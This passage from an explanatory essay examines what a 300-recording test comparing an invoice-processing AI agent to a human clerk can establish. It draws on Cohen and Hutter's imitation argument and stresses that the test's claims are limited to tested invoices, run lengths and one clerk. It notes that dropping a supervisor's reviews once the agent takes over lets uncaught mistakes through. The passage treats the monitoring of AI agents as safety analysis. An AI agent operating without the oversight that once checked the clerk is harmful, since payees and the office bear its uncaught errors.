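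People also get better at a job over time. A clerk may need two months to master new accounting software, and recordings of single invoices show only fragments of that learning. The agent might gain part of this ability by writing notes to itself. If the developer instead keeps training the agent on the job to get more invoices right, it stops being a pure imitator, and Cohen and Hutter's argument no longer applies. Imitating the learning would require recordings that last the full two months, each counting as one run. A test with 300 runs would take 50 years of clerks' work.

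### What closeness to a clerk establishes

An office that relies on the test of 300 recordings can claim that, for invoices like those tested and runs no longer than those tested, no event is more than one percentage point more likely with the agent than with this clerk. A claim about another clerk, other kinds of invoices or longer runs needs its own evidence. Cohen and colleagues similarly qualify their claim about their help-seeking imitator, calling it only relatively "safe".

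The test limits only the difference between the agent and the clerk. If nobody has measured how often the clerk pays the wrong account, the test sets no limit on how often the agent will.

The clerk's record also depends on the office. A supervisor may have reviewed every large payment, and the clerk may have been careful because a serious mistake could get them fired. The office accepted the clerk with those safeguards in place. If it stops the supervisor's reviews when the agent takes over, mistakes that the supervisor used to catch will go through, even if the agent makes no more of them than the clerk did.
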